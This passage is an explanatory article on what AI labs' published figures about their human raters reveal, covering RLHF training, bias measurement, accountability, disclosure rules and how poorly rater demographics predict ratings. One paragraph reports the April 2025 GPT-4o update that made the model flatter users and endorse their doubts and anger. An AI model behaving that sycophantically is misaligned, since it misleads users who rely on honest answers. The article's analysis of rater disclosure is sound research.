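# What published facts about an AI lab's human raters can tell outsiders

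## How human raters shape a model, and what outsiders want to know

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind first train one on an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it tends to reproduce the documents' contents, including abuse and falsehoods. Labs therefore train it further, and for part of this training they pay people to compare, score or write answers. These people are called raters (researchers also call them annotators, labelers or crowdworkers), and all the raters who contribute to one model make up its rater pool.

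Labs sometimes publish statistics about the rater pool, such as how many people it has and their location, sex, age, education or politics. These composition figures interest outsiders because the raters' judgements help to shape a product that many people consult, and if the pool leans some way, the model may lean with it. But a lot happens between the raters and the finished model, and an outsider who hopes to use a composition figure to detect bias or hold the lab to account has to understand it.

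### From a prompt to a tuned model

Before raters compare any answers, the lab has usually tuned the base model on sample answers, written by people or other models, so that it responds to questions in a usable form. Suppose the lab then gives this model a user's question about whether their city should raise the minimum wage, and has it produce two answers. One lays out the arguments on both sides without taking a position, and the other recommends an increase and gives reasons. A rater reads both and picks the one they think is better.

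Raters judge which answer is better by following a rubric, a set of written instructions and criteria. The lab and the company that supplies the raters agree on the rubric in advance. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes these rubrics as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. A rubric that ranks balance above usefulness favours the two-sided answer, but the same rater may choose the recommendation if the rubric ranks usefulness first.

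A rating is often a mark on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert reports that early work at Anthropic used an eight-step scale but kept only the direction of the preference for training. A rater who can hardly tell the answers apart may therefore leave the same record as a rater who finds one of them outrageous. The rating also only compares the two answers, so the rater picks one even if both are wrong.

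If several raters have judged the same pair, the lab may combine their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. It then uses the ratings to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, which treats the raters' choices as signs of a single hidden standard of quality and adjusts the reward model until the answers raters chose tend to outscore the ones they rejected. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater picks one over the other.

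Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so no rater has to read them. The training procedure then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting far from where it started. Through the reward model, a rater's choice about the minimum wage can affect replies about rent control or tariffs, even if no rater gave an opinion on those topics. This is a large part of why people care who the raters are.

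Labs can also train a language model directly on raters' choices, without a reward model. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, raises the probability of the answer the rater chose relative to the one the rater rejected, with the largest adjustments where the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. It has the same mathematical objective as training with a reward model. Outsiders have no separate reward model to inspect, but anyone who has both the starting model and the tuned one can recover an implied score for an answer by comparing the probabilities the two models assign to it.

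Commercial training is more complicated than either route. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), labs rarely run the sequence just once for production systems, and they keep updating the ratings, safety policies and reward models. Lambert describes ratings that arrive in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, with a larger share of the early batches going unused because of quality problems. AI systems also do some of the rating, and the balance between human and AI ratings in the latest models is not public.

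Users' feedback also shapes a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held the flattery in check. All of this could have happened without any change in the pool of paid raters.

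### Three questions about one figure

A hypothetical lab discloses only that 1,000 raters judged its newest model's answers, and that 60% of the raters were from group A and 40% from group B. The groups could be two countries, two sexes or the supporters of two parties. An outsider may want to know whether the model leans towards A, whether the raters made it lean, or whether the lab consulted the right people. These questions need different evidence, though they are easy to confuse.

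An outsider can study whether a model leans by examining its answers, without knowing anything about the raters. But measuring output bias (a systematic lean in the finished model's answers) requires a stated standard for what counts as no lean. A dispute from 2026 shows how much the result can depend on that standard. The *Washington Post* put political questions to several chatbots and reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning argument 80% of the time. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that found a similar result under the newspaper's own conditions, which included a 30-word limit. The share fell to 62.0% without the word limit, and to 34.0% without any of the newspaper's style instructions. It fell further, to 15.8%, when the replication also left out questions on which few Democrats or few Republicans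 hold the position that the test assigned to their side.

But when AI judges scored the answers for their overall leaning, and not just for whether both sides appeared, they placed 67.4% of GPT-5.5's responses at least somewhat left of centre and 10.5% solidly left. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, which reports OpenAI's own measurements, found near-objective answers to neutral prompts, moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, and signs of bias in fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses. All of these findings could be accurate, but none is based on the 60/40 figure. At most, that figure suggests which topics to test the model on, such as immigration if A and B disagree about it.

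If the tests do find a lean towards A, the model may have had it before the ratings, so the 60% may not be the cause. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined three families of open models and the documents they were trained on. In every dataset, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, by factors between 1.66 and 6.29. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the training data correlated strongly with the stances of the models (r = 0.88), and the pattern was already present in most of the base models. A correlation over eight issues does not prove that the documents produced the lean, but it makes them a serious alternative explanation to the raters. A model with a left-leaning rater pool might therefore lean left even if the pool had made no difference.

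Testing whether the raters caused the lean requires changing the raters and keeping everything else the same. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this on a small scale in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers from one shared set, all on gender-related topics. They then tuned separate copies of each of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Copies tuned on liberals' ratings did 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than copies tuned on conservatives' ratings, and copies tuned on women's ratings did 3.4 points better on toxicity than those tuned on men's.

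So the choice of raters can have a modest effect on particular qualities of the finished model. The researchers found that technical choices had stronger effects. For example, keeping every rater's verdict cut toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict did. The models were small and the subject narrow, so I don't expect the effects to be the same size in a commercial system.

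An outsider who has only the 60/40 figure cannot run such a comparison, which requires ratings sorted by group and the means to retrain the model.

A lopsided pool may also be harmless. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, compare rating with survey research, where a skewed sample distorts the result only if the traits that draw people into the sample also affect their answers. In their example, a keen cyclist who is annoyed by cars in the bike lane is more likely than others both to accept a job labelling photographs of bike-lane violations and to see violations in them. If members of A and B would choose similarly between the two minimum-wage answers, a 60/40 pool and a 40/60 pool would produce much the same data.

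Whether the lab consulted the right people is the question on which composition figures bear most directly. Even so, they settle nothing until someone decides what the raters are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension.** Raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI's researchers took this view of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, when they wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". A complaint that such a pool fails to represent the public is misplaced, because nobody meant it to.
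- **Evidence.** Raters supply information that the designers lack. If the information concerns medicine, the lab should pick people who know medicine. If it concerns what the public finds offensive, a representative sample is the natural choice, and if it concerns who might suffer harm, a wide range of people matters more than exact proportions.
- **Authority.** Raters decide, somewhat as a small legislature would, and their claim to do so rests on random and representative selection.

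A 60/40 split might not matter under extension but be a serious defect under authority. It could also be exactly right, if A makes up 60% of the relevant population. That population could be the model's users, everyone its answers affect, or the citizens of one country. Eckman and colleagues ask which one is relevant but leave the question open, and nobody can answer it by counting raters.

### What holding a lab to account involves

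Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Writers on AI have since adopted this definition, which is narrower than the word's frequent use as a synonym for openness. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single journalist. For raters, the actor is the lab, which hired them, wrote or approved the rubric and decided how to use the ratings.

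Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from volunteering information, and Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, does the same for AI. Bad publicity can count as a consequence, as fines do, and an ombudsman who cannot punish may still pass a finding to somebody who can. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds the standards against which the forum judges, which matter a good deal here.

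The invented disclosure meets almost none of Bovens's conditions for accountability. The lab was not obliged to publish it. The figure was addressed to everyone, so nobody in particular has the job of examining it or the right to ask how the lab counted its 1,000 people. No standard sets what the split should be, and the lab faces no consequences if it is wrong. In Bovens's terms, the disclosure is transparency, which a forum needs but which is not enough to create one.

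Consultation also differs from accountability, because it comes before a decision and accountability comes after. Even a perfectly representative pool of raters doesn't make a lab accountable, and a lab that uses its own staff as raters can still answer for the results to a regulator with the power to block a release. Coyne also warns of labs that advertise their raters' independence while keeping much of the control. The raters then seem responsible for a harmful answer, although the lab still has most of the responsibility.

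### From the 60% to the model's answers

The claim that an outsider would most like to draw from the invented disclosure is that the model favours group A's views because 60% of its raters belong to A. For that to be true, all of the following have to hold:

1. Group A supplied something like 60% of the ratings that the lab used in training, and not merely 60% of the people on its books.
2. Members of A and members of B, faced with the same answers, tend to choose differently.
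3. The rubric left raters enough room to follow their own views.
4. The difference between the groups' ratings reflects those views, and not that some individuals rate more strictly than others or change their habits over time.
5. Training carried the difference into the model, by way of a reward model or directly, and neither the base model nor the other reward signals drowned it.
6. The finished model leans towards A by a stated standard, and would lean less if the lab had used a different pool.

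An outsider who gave each of these conditions an 80% chance of holding, and treated them as independent, would give the whole claim about a 25% chance. The numbers are only illustrative, and the conditions are not really independent. For instance, a tight rubric leaves raters less room for judgment, which also narrows the gap between the groups' choices.

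## What labs publish about their raters, and whom the figures count

The first condition on that list, that group A supplied about 60% of the ratings, is hard for outsiders to check, although a lab knows whom it paid and could publish the split. Labs publish very little about their raters, and the figures they do release usually count people rather than the ratings a model learns from. A group's share of the raters can differ enough from its share of the ratings to reverse a 60/40 split.

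### OpenAI's account of the InstructGPT raters

OpenAI gave the fullest early account of its raters in 2022, when it described InstructGPT. The model is long obsolete, but the account is still worth reading closely because it contains many of the facts an outsider would ask for, yet those facts support few easy conclusions.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI to help train InstructGPT. They ranked answers and also wrote sample answers for the first stage of tuning. Most of the training prompts for that stage (11,295 of 12,725) came from the contractors too, although researchers generated many of these by recombining examples written for a single instruction. Customers supplied most of the prompts for the reward model (26,584 of 33,207), and the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each. The contractors therefore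 influenced InstructGPT through both their writing and their rankings, and a headcount does not distinguish between these kinds of influence.

Candidates for the job first went through a screening process with four parts:

- OpenAI's researchers labelled a set of prompts and answers as sensitive or not, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
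- They had candidates rank several answers to the same prompt, and compared the rankings with their own.
- They gave candidates delicate prompts to answer and marked the replies from 1 to 7.
- They asked which topics or cultural groups each candidate felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about. They wanted a team that covered a broad range, and explained that for legal reasons they could not hire on demographic criteria.

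The final choice was partly subjective, with soft cutoffs at 75% agreement and an average mark of 6.

This screening makes composition figures harder to interpret, because it selects people whose judgement resembles the staff's. Suppose that 100 members of A and 100 members of B apply to the hypothetical lab, which admits only the 90 from A and 60 from B who share its staff's view of what counts as offensive. Its pool is then 60% A and 40% B. Everyone in the pool has the same outlook on offensive speech, though an outsider who saw that split might expect two. The raters from B would also be a poor guide to opinion in their group, because the lab turned away every applicant from B who disagreed with its staff.

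Real screening is less strict than this, and InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Still, the researchers found that it mattered little which of the raters a reward model learned from. They divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on the rankings of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the held-out raters 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. But all five groups came from the same screened pool, so the experiment could not show how a differently chosen pool would have changed InstructGPT.

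Anthropic, by contrast, did not filter its crowdworkers by agreement in its 2022 work on training a helpful and harmless assistant. It later found that they agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. An outsider can't tell from that number whether the crowdworkers were careless or simply had different views. A lab should want the figure to rise in the first case but not in the second.

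### Nineteen replies from forty people

OpenAI's demographic figures came from a voluntary, anonymous survey of the contractors. Nineteen replied, a little under half of the pool. OpenAI published the results as percentages, from which the counts are easy to work out. Fourteen of the nineteen were under 35, and seventeen had at least an undergraduate degree. Nine were men, eight were women, one chose "nonbinary / other" and one apparently skipped the question. Four were Filipino, four Bangladeshi and three American, with one each from seven other countries. Readers might not guess that "22% Filipino" refers to four people. The published results include nothing about politics.

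If the 21 or so contractors who didn't answer the survey could have been anyone, then between 35% and 88% of the whole pool were under 35, and between 20% and 75% were women. The ends of these ranges are extreme cases and the truth was probably nearer the middle, but narrowing the ranges means assuming that those contractors resembled the nineteen who answered. All nineteen also said they were glad to have done the job. The same may have been true of all forty, or contented contractors may have been more likely to reply.

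The choice of categories also matters. OpenAI said its raters mostly came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Ten of the nineteen respondents described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, but only four had a Southeast Asian nationality. The published list of ethnicities has no entry for South Asians, so some of the Bangladeshi and Indian respondents may have chosen the nearest available label. An outsider who relied on OpenAI's summary could easily have overestimated the number of Filipinos among the respondents and underestimated the number of Bangladeshis.

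Anonymity encourages candour and protects the contractors' privacy, but it presumably also prevented OpenAI from matching a person's survey reply to their rankings. The survey therefore cannot show whether Filipino and American contractors ranked answers differently, or how much of the ranking each group did.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, got a low response to its demographic survey. In another 2022 study, it paid 324 crowdworkers to try to provoke its models into harmful answers, and 115 of them completed the survey.

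OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their forty contractors were not the only people who influenced InstructGPT. The researchers' own preferences reached the contractors through the instructions and a shared chat room for hard cases, and customers' prompts determined what the contractors ranked. The researchers added that these customers did not represent everyone who used language models, let alone everyone the models affected. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. The demographic survey describes only the contractors, so outsiders cannot use it to learn about most of the people who influenced InstructGPT.

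### What labs publish now

Disclosure has not become fuller since. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, awarding a point for each one a company's disclosures satisfied. The average was 40.69, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may come from a harder test, since 55 indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. This December 2025 edition is the latest. It covers models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which both companies have since replaced.

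Three of the hundred indicators concern new data that people make for a lab, a category that includes ratings:

- **Sources.** What are the five largest sources of this data, by volume?
- **Instructions.** What does the company tell each of those sources to do?
- **Labour.** How does the company pay the workers, where are they, and what protections do they have?

Only location describes who the raters are. A company could earn all three points without publishing how many raters it has, or anything about their age, sex, education or politics. The indicators were designed more for assessing working conditions than bias, and are better suited to that.

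Even so, few companies do well. The three indicators belong to a group of twelve about how companies acquire data. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned no points in that group, so they met none of the three. OpenAI earned one point. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which publishes the index, records zeros for both instructions and labour. OpenAI was one of seven companies that wrote their own reports (Stanford CRFM, 2025), so the zeros are not simply the result of outside researchers overlooking a document. AI21 Labs earned eleven points, so it met at least two of the three indicators. IBM earned all twelve, and the remaining companies earned between two and seven.

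Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* awards IBM the points for instructions and labour because the company created no new human-generated data for the model. That is a fair way to score openness, since "none" is a complete answer, but someone who saw only IBM's 100% score might think the company had described its raters in detail rather than declared that there were none. Similarly, Wan and colleagues recall that disclosures about human labour improved in the index's 2024 edition partly because several companies clarified that they did not use any.

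A company can also earn the point for the instructions indicator without publishing the text its raters follow. If an outside vendor manages the raters, the company has to disclose only what it told the vendor. The vendor may then rewrite those instructions, shorten them or add examples before any rater sees them.

### Academic papers are not much better

Commercial secrecy cannot fully explain the labs' silence, because academics also leave out most of these facts. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The papers contained 2,667 annotation tasks, in each of which people followed one set of instructions on one set of data. The researchers used an AI model to extract the details. On a test set of 41 papers, the model agreed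 with the researchers' settled answers about as well as two human readers agreed with each other.

The table gives the share of tasks for which a paper reported each fact.

| Fact about the annotators | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total number | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Items per annotator | 16.4% | 25.2% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
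| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Some of these numbers come from generous counting. Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted education as reported whenever a paper called its annotators experts, and they accepted indirect hints about residence, such as a mention of a local club. They also found their papers by searching titles and abstracts for words like "annotator", which probably favoured authors who take annotation seriously. The figure for politics represents 14 of 1,901 tasks, so an outsider can almost never learn from a paper whether liberal and conservative annotators are present in the right proportions.

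Papers whose annotators judged a model's output, which is the work most like rating, consistently reported less than papers that built datasets. They more often left out how the researchers recruited, trained and paid annotators, and how they controlled quality. These omissions matter because such judgements often support a paper's main claim.

Asking authors to improve their reporting may have had only a limited effect. In 2022 the field's main conferences introduced a checklist that prompts authors to consider how they describe data and annotation. Reporting was already improving. It rose slightly that year, then improved more slowly than before, and the researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate gain. They are rightly cautious about the cause, since the checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading, and the conferences adopted it at different times.

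### What the law requires

Legal duties might succeed where voluntary disclosure has not, but the main rules on training data barely touch the people who rate answers.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data, including where the datasets came from, roughly how many data points they contain and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. If a dataset has labels, the developer must also describe the types of labels. A lab could presumably do this by stating that its data include people's preferences between pairs of answers. The statute does not require the lab to disclose who those people were or what rubric they followed.

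The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The template has sections for public datasets, licensed and other private data, web crawls, user data, synthetic data and any other sources, but no dedicated field for the makeup of a rater pool. The duties in both places focus more on copyright and the origin of documents, which helps explain why they fit raters poorly.

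China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, deal with labelling more directly. Article 8 requires providers to write clear, specific and workable labelling rules, check samples of the labels for accuracy, and train the labellers. Article 19 requires providers to explain their labelling rules to the authorities during an inspection, along with the source, scale and types of their training data. A Chinese regulator can therefore demand the labelling rules, which outsiders in California cannot do under AB 2013. But the measures do not require providers to publish these rules, and they do not regulate the sex, age or politics of the labellers.

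So a lab could comply with all three sets of rules without publishing anything like the 60/40 figure. A lab that publishes such a figure usually does so voluntarily, and it chooses what to count.

### From people to ratings

Even if the hypothetical lab reported its figure honestly and every rater answered the survey, there are several reasons why a group that makes up 60% of the raters might not have given 60% of the ratings.

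A lab may not know who all its raters are. If it buys ratings from three vendors, it may get its total of 1,000 by adding their lists together, in which case anyone who works for two of the vendors is counted twice. A vendor may also subcontract some of the work and report only the people it hired itself. On several of the index's indicators, Wan and colleagues give the point to a company that admits it lacks the information and names the party it depends on. That seems a reasonable way to score candour, but it gives outsiders a company name instead of a figure.

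The date of the count matters too. Suppose the lab counts its raters in December and finds 600 members of A and 400 of B, but another 400 members of B worked on the same model earlier in the year and then left. A would make up 60% of the December count but only 43% of the 1,400 people who contributed. The December figure would accurately describe the current workforce but not the people who shaped the model. Because ratings can arrive in batches over weeks or months, a lab could publish such a figure without intending to mislead.

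Unequal workloads can distort the figures more than either of these. Suppose the lab collected 100,000 ratings, and 50 of its 1,000 raters worked more or less full time and produced 80,000 of them. Ten of those 50 belong to A and 40 to B. The other 950 raters split the remaining 20,000 equally.

| | Members of A | Members of B | Ratings each | Ratings from A | Ratings from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
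| 50 heavy contributors | 10 | 40 | 1,600 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| 950 occasional contributors | 590 | 360 | about 21 | about 12,400 | about 7,600 |
| Whole pool | 600 | 400 | 100 on average | about 28,400 | about 71,600 |

Group A makes up 60% of the raters but supplied about 28% of the ratings. An outsider relying on the published 60% would test the model for a lean towards A, when the ratings make a lean away from A more likely.

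Group A's share of the ratings depends heavily on how many of the 50 heavy contributors belong to A. It would be about 13% if all of them belonged to B and about 92% if all of them belonged to A. The lab could truthfully publish the same 60/40 split in either case.

Concentration also reduces the number of independent judgements behind the data. Survey statisticians measure this with an effective sample size, which here gives an effective number of raters. If *w* is the number of ratings that each person gave, the formula is

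effective number = (sum of *w*)² ÷ (sum of *w*²)

When everyone contributes equally, this equals the headcount. In the example, the sum of *w* is 100,000, and its square is 10 billion. The 50 heavy contributors add 50 × 1,600², or 128 million, to the sum of *w*², and the other 950 people together add about 0.4 million. Dividing 10 billion by 128.4 million gives about 78.

So individual quirks affect the data from the pool of 1,000 about as much as they would with 78 people doing equal amounts of work. The effect of random individual differences on an average shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so it would be about 3.6 times as large as the headcount suggests. The same calculation within each group gives an effective 31 raters for A's 600 members and 50 for B's 400. The formula assumes that raters' quirks are independent, so even 78 is too high if the heavy contributors share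 an office or a supervisor.

Real workloads can be this uneven. In Anthropic's 2022 study of attempts to provoke harmful answers, about 50 of roughly 300 crowdworkers produced around 80% of the attempts. Even if the work was divided equally among those 50, and equally among everyone else, the effective number of contributors was only about 77. The hypothetical lab has more than three times as many people but almost the same effective number, because its extra 700 occasional contributors add less than one effective rater.

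The shares can also change depending on what is counted. An InstructGPT contractor who ranked four answers to a prompt produced six pairwise comparisons, while one who ranked nine produced 36. A contractor who often received the longer lists would have a larger share of the comparisons than of the prompts. Which share matters more depends on how the lab weights the data in training, so a lab that reports who supplied its ratings also needs to specify what it counted as one rating.

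Publishing an average workload beside the headcount would not help much either. In the example, the average is 100 ratings per person, but nobody in the pool gave close to 100.

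## How well a rater's background predicts a rating

The hypothetical lab could remove one doubt by publishing that group A gave 60% of the ratings, not just that it made up 60% of the raters. An outsider would still need to know whether members of A and B tend to choose differently between the same answers.

Researchers have studied how well background predicts ratings using datasets that record each person's ratings separately, along with some facts about the person. Most of these datasets concern offensive, toxic or hateful language, and few concern the choice between two chatbot answers. They show fairly consistently that a person's background predicts their ratings poorly. Background can still affect the average rating of a large pool, mostly because of how averaging works.

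### How much of the variation background explains

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten sets of ratings of texts. For each set, they used a statistical method called regression to predict ratings from the raters' recorded traits. They also gave every text its own baseline, since some comments are ruder than others. The regression divides the variance of the ratings (a measure of how widely they spread) into a part linked to the raters' traits, a part linked to the text, and a remainder. The table shows six of the ten sets.

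| What people judged | Raters' traits | The text | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Irony in social media posts | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Social bias in online posts | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Acceptability of people's actions | 0.5% | 50.8% | 48.7% |

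Hu and Collier give the share for traits as 1.4% to 10.6%, though their table also includes the 0.5% in the last row. These shares are small. If someone had to guess how offensive a stranger would find a comment, knowing the stranger's traits would reduce the typical error by only about 1.5%. The highest figure, for toxicity, comes from a dataset that recorded attitudes and habits as well as demographics. A lab's composition figures would rarely include attitudes or habits.

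A rater's background almost always leaves much of the variation in ratings unexplained. The rest comes partly from temperament, moral beliefs and personal experience, which most datasets don't record, and partly from inconsistency, since people sometimes contradict their own earlier ratings.

The regression adds a fixed amount to a person's predicted ratings for each trait, so it may also miss effects that depend on a combination of traits, such as an effect of age that exists only among conservatives. Hu and Collier call it a weak baseline for this reason.

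For comparison, Hu and Collier ran the same kind of analysis on a survey of 2,728 Americans about the 2012 presidential election. Traits explained 71.9% of the variance in how people voted, and Hu and Collier attribute this high figure to political polarization. The traits again included attitudes and behaviour, some of which may be closely related to the vote itself, so this isn't a pure test of demographics. But the result does show that background can predict a judgement very well once the judgement has become a matter of group loyalty.

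The low figures may not apply to political bias. None of the ten datasets asked people to choose between two answers about the minimum wage or immigration, and partisans might divide over those far more sharply than over rude comments. But a rater who firmly supports a higher minimum wage may still prefer the two-sided answer, especially if the rubric asks for balance.

The same researchers later found a case in which raters' traits explained more than the text did. For *iNews* (2025), Hu and Collier had 291 people in Britain report their emotional reactions to news posts. Forty-seven traits, including personality, emotional reactivity and trust in particular news outlets, explained 15.2% of the variance in how stirred up people felt, while the posts explained 13.1%. With 47 traits and 291 people, a regression would fit some of the differences between people by chance, which could account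 for perhaps three of the 15.2 percentage points. The study suggests that richer descriptions of raters would predict more, but they would need far more detail than country, sex and age.

### Differences between groups and between people

There could still be real differences between groups even if background explains only a small share of the variance in ratings. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) reported several. For their dataset, POPQUORN, they recruited Americans to match the national population by sex, age and race. In one part, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5, giving 13,036 ratings.

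In a study by Pei and Jurgens, Black raters scored the same comments about 0.29 points higher than white raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them about 0.31 points higher than the youngest raters did. Men's and women's scores barely differed. Pei and Jurgens concluded that background plays a significant role in ratings and that a balanced pool would reduce bias.

Their regression gave each comment its own baseline but did not give one to each rater. Each rater judged about 50 comments, so if one Hispanic rater happens to be lenient, about 50 ratings come out low, and the regression treats each one as separate evidence about Hispanic raters. This makes the group differences look much more certain than they are.

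Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reran the analysis with a baseline for each rater. The estimated differences barely changed; the gap between Black and Asian raters, for example, went from 0.183 to 0.187 points. But the standard error of that gap, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate, rose from 0.045 to 0.160, and none of the differences remained statistically significant. Squaring that 3.6-fold increase gives about 13, so the 13,036 ratings give about as much information for comparing these groups as 1,000 independent ones would.

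With the larger standard error from the reanalysis, the data are consistent with Black raters scoring comments anywhere from 0.13 points lower to 0.50 points higher than Asian raters. So 262 people are too few to tell whether the groups rate alike, even when they supply thousands of ratings.

Maurer and colleagues also ran a broader analysis of four datasets on harmful language, including POPQUORN. Besides the raters' traits, they considered hundreds of features of the texts, such as the number of slurs, and many combinations of traits and features. Testing so many possible effects would turn up some by chance, so they used a method that pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero. They kept an effect if its 90% credible interval, the range likely to contain the true value, excluded zero.

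The method kept no background trait on its own in either POPQUORN or the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has 1,385 raters. Most of the variables it did keep were features of the texts. This is strong evidence against large, uniform differences between groups in these two datasets, but weaker evidence against small differences, which the method tends to remove.

Some combinations of factors did predict ratings. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised the ratings of older people more than those of younger people. In the hate speech corpus, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. If a pool had equal numbers of these four groups, the differences could cancel out in the averages for age. An outsider who saw separate figures for age and politics would not know how many raters were older conservatives, which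 the effect depends on.

One surviving combination was probably due to chance. Hindu raters appeared to respond differently to texts full of slang, misspellings and foreign characters, but Maurer and colleagues found that more Hindu raters had happened to receive such texts and had tended to rate those particular ones as not hateful.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained a model to predict the toxicity ratings of 5,002 people. They added components for the groups that people belonged to by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and then shuffled people among the groups at random. The model predicted no better with the real groups than with the shuffled ones. However, it had already learned from each person's past ratings, so the experiment showed only that group membership did not improve predictions based on those ratings.

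*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing people's age, gender, race and education helps a model predict their ratings. It used 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans, on matters from politeness to the safety of chatbot conversations. When the model had been trained on other ratings by the same people, adding the four traits improved its predictions a little, and adding the identity of the individual rater improved them much more. When the training data included no ratings by those people, the four traits gave almost no improvement. This second case is closer to the position of outsiders, who don't have the raters' past ratings.

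Even the small gain for raters the model had already seen came mainly from those whose combination of traits was unique in the data. The model had apparently used a description such as "a Hispanic woman of 40 to 44 with a college degree" to identify one person and learn how she rated, and had learned little about how Hispanic women rate in general.

This is strong evidence against being able to guess a stranger's ratings from a profile. It is weaker evidence against modest differences between group averages, because the test scored the model on predicting individual ratings. If one group's average rating were a tenth of a point higher than another's, the most likely rating from a member of either group would usually be the same.

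### Two pools with the same composition

In a further test, Maurer and colleagues used D3CODE, a dataset of toxicity ratings from several countries, with 4,309 raters and an average of about 32 ratings per text. They randomly split the raters into two halves. Both halves had rated the same texts under the same instructions, and they had similar distributions of age, gender, country and other traits, so an outsider could not have told them apart from their composition figures.

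The researchers then looked for effects in each half separately. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. For instance, Egyptian raters responded differently to abusive words in one half, but this effect did not survive in the other. The only rater characteristic that survived on its own in both halves was the importance people attach to protecting others from harm, a moral attitude that labs do not usually report.

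The mismatch may have arisen partly by chance, from how people were split into halves, and partly because some effects were real but too weak to detect reliably with about 2,150 people. Suppose that every effect was real and had a two-in-three chance of being detected in each half. Four in nine effects would then be detected in both halves and eight in nine in at least one, so half of the detected effects would appear in both. The result is therefore compatible with stable group differences that are hard to measure.

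The result still counts against treating pools with the same composition as interchangeable. Each half had more than twice as many people as the hypothetical lab employs, and the conditions were probably matched as closely as they ever will be. An auditor who found that group A favoured some kind of answer in one pool could not assume that it would do so in another. Two real labs would also differ in their screening, prompts and rubrics.

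### Where groups do differ

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) did find differences in how people choose between chatbots. In its project, HUMAINE, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, held the same conversation with two unnamed models at once and then picked the better one or declared a tie. This task is much closer to a lab rater's job than scoring rude comments is.

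The researchers ranked the models for the whole sample and within each group. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

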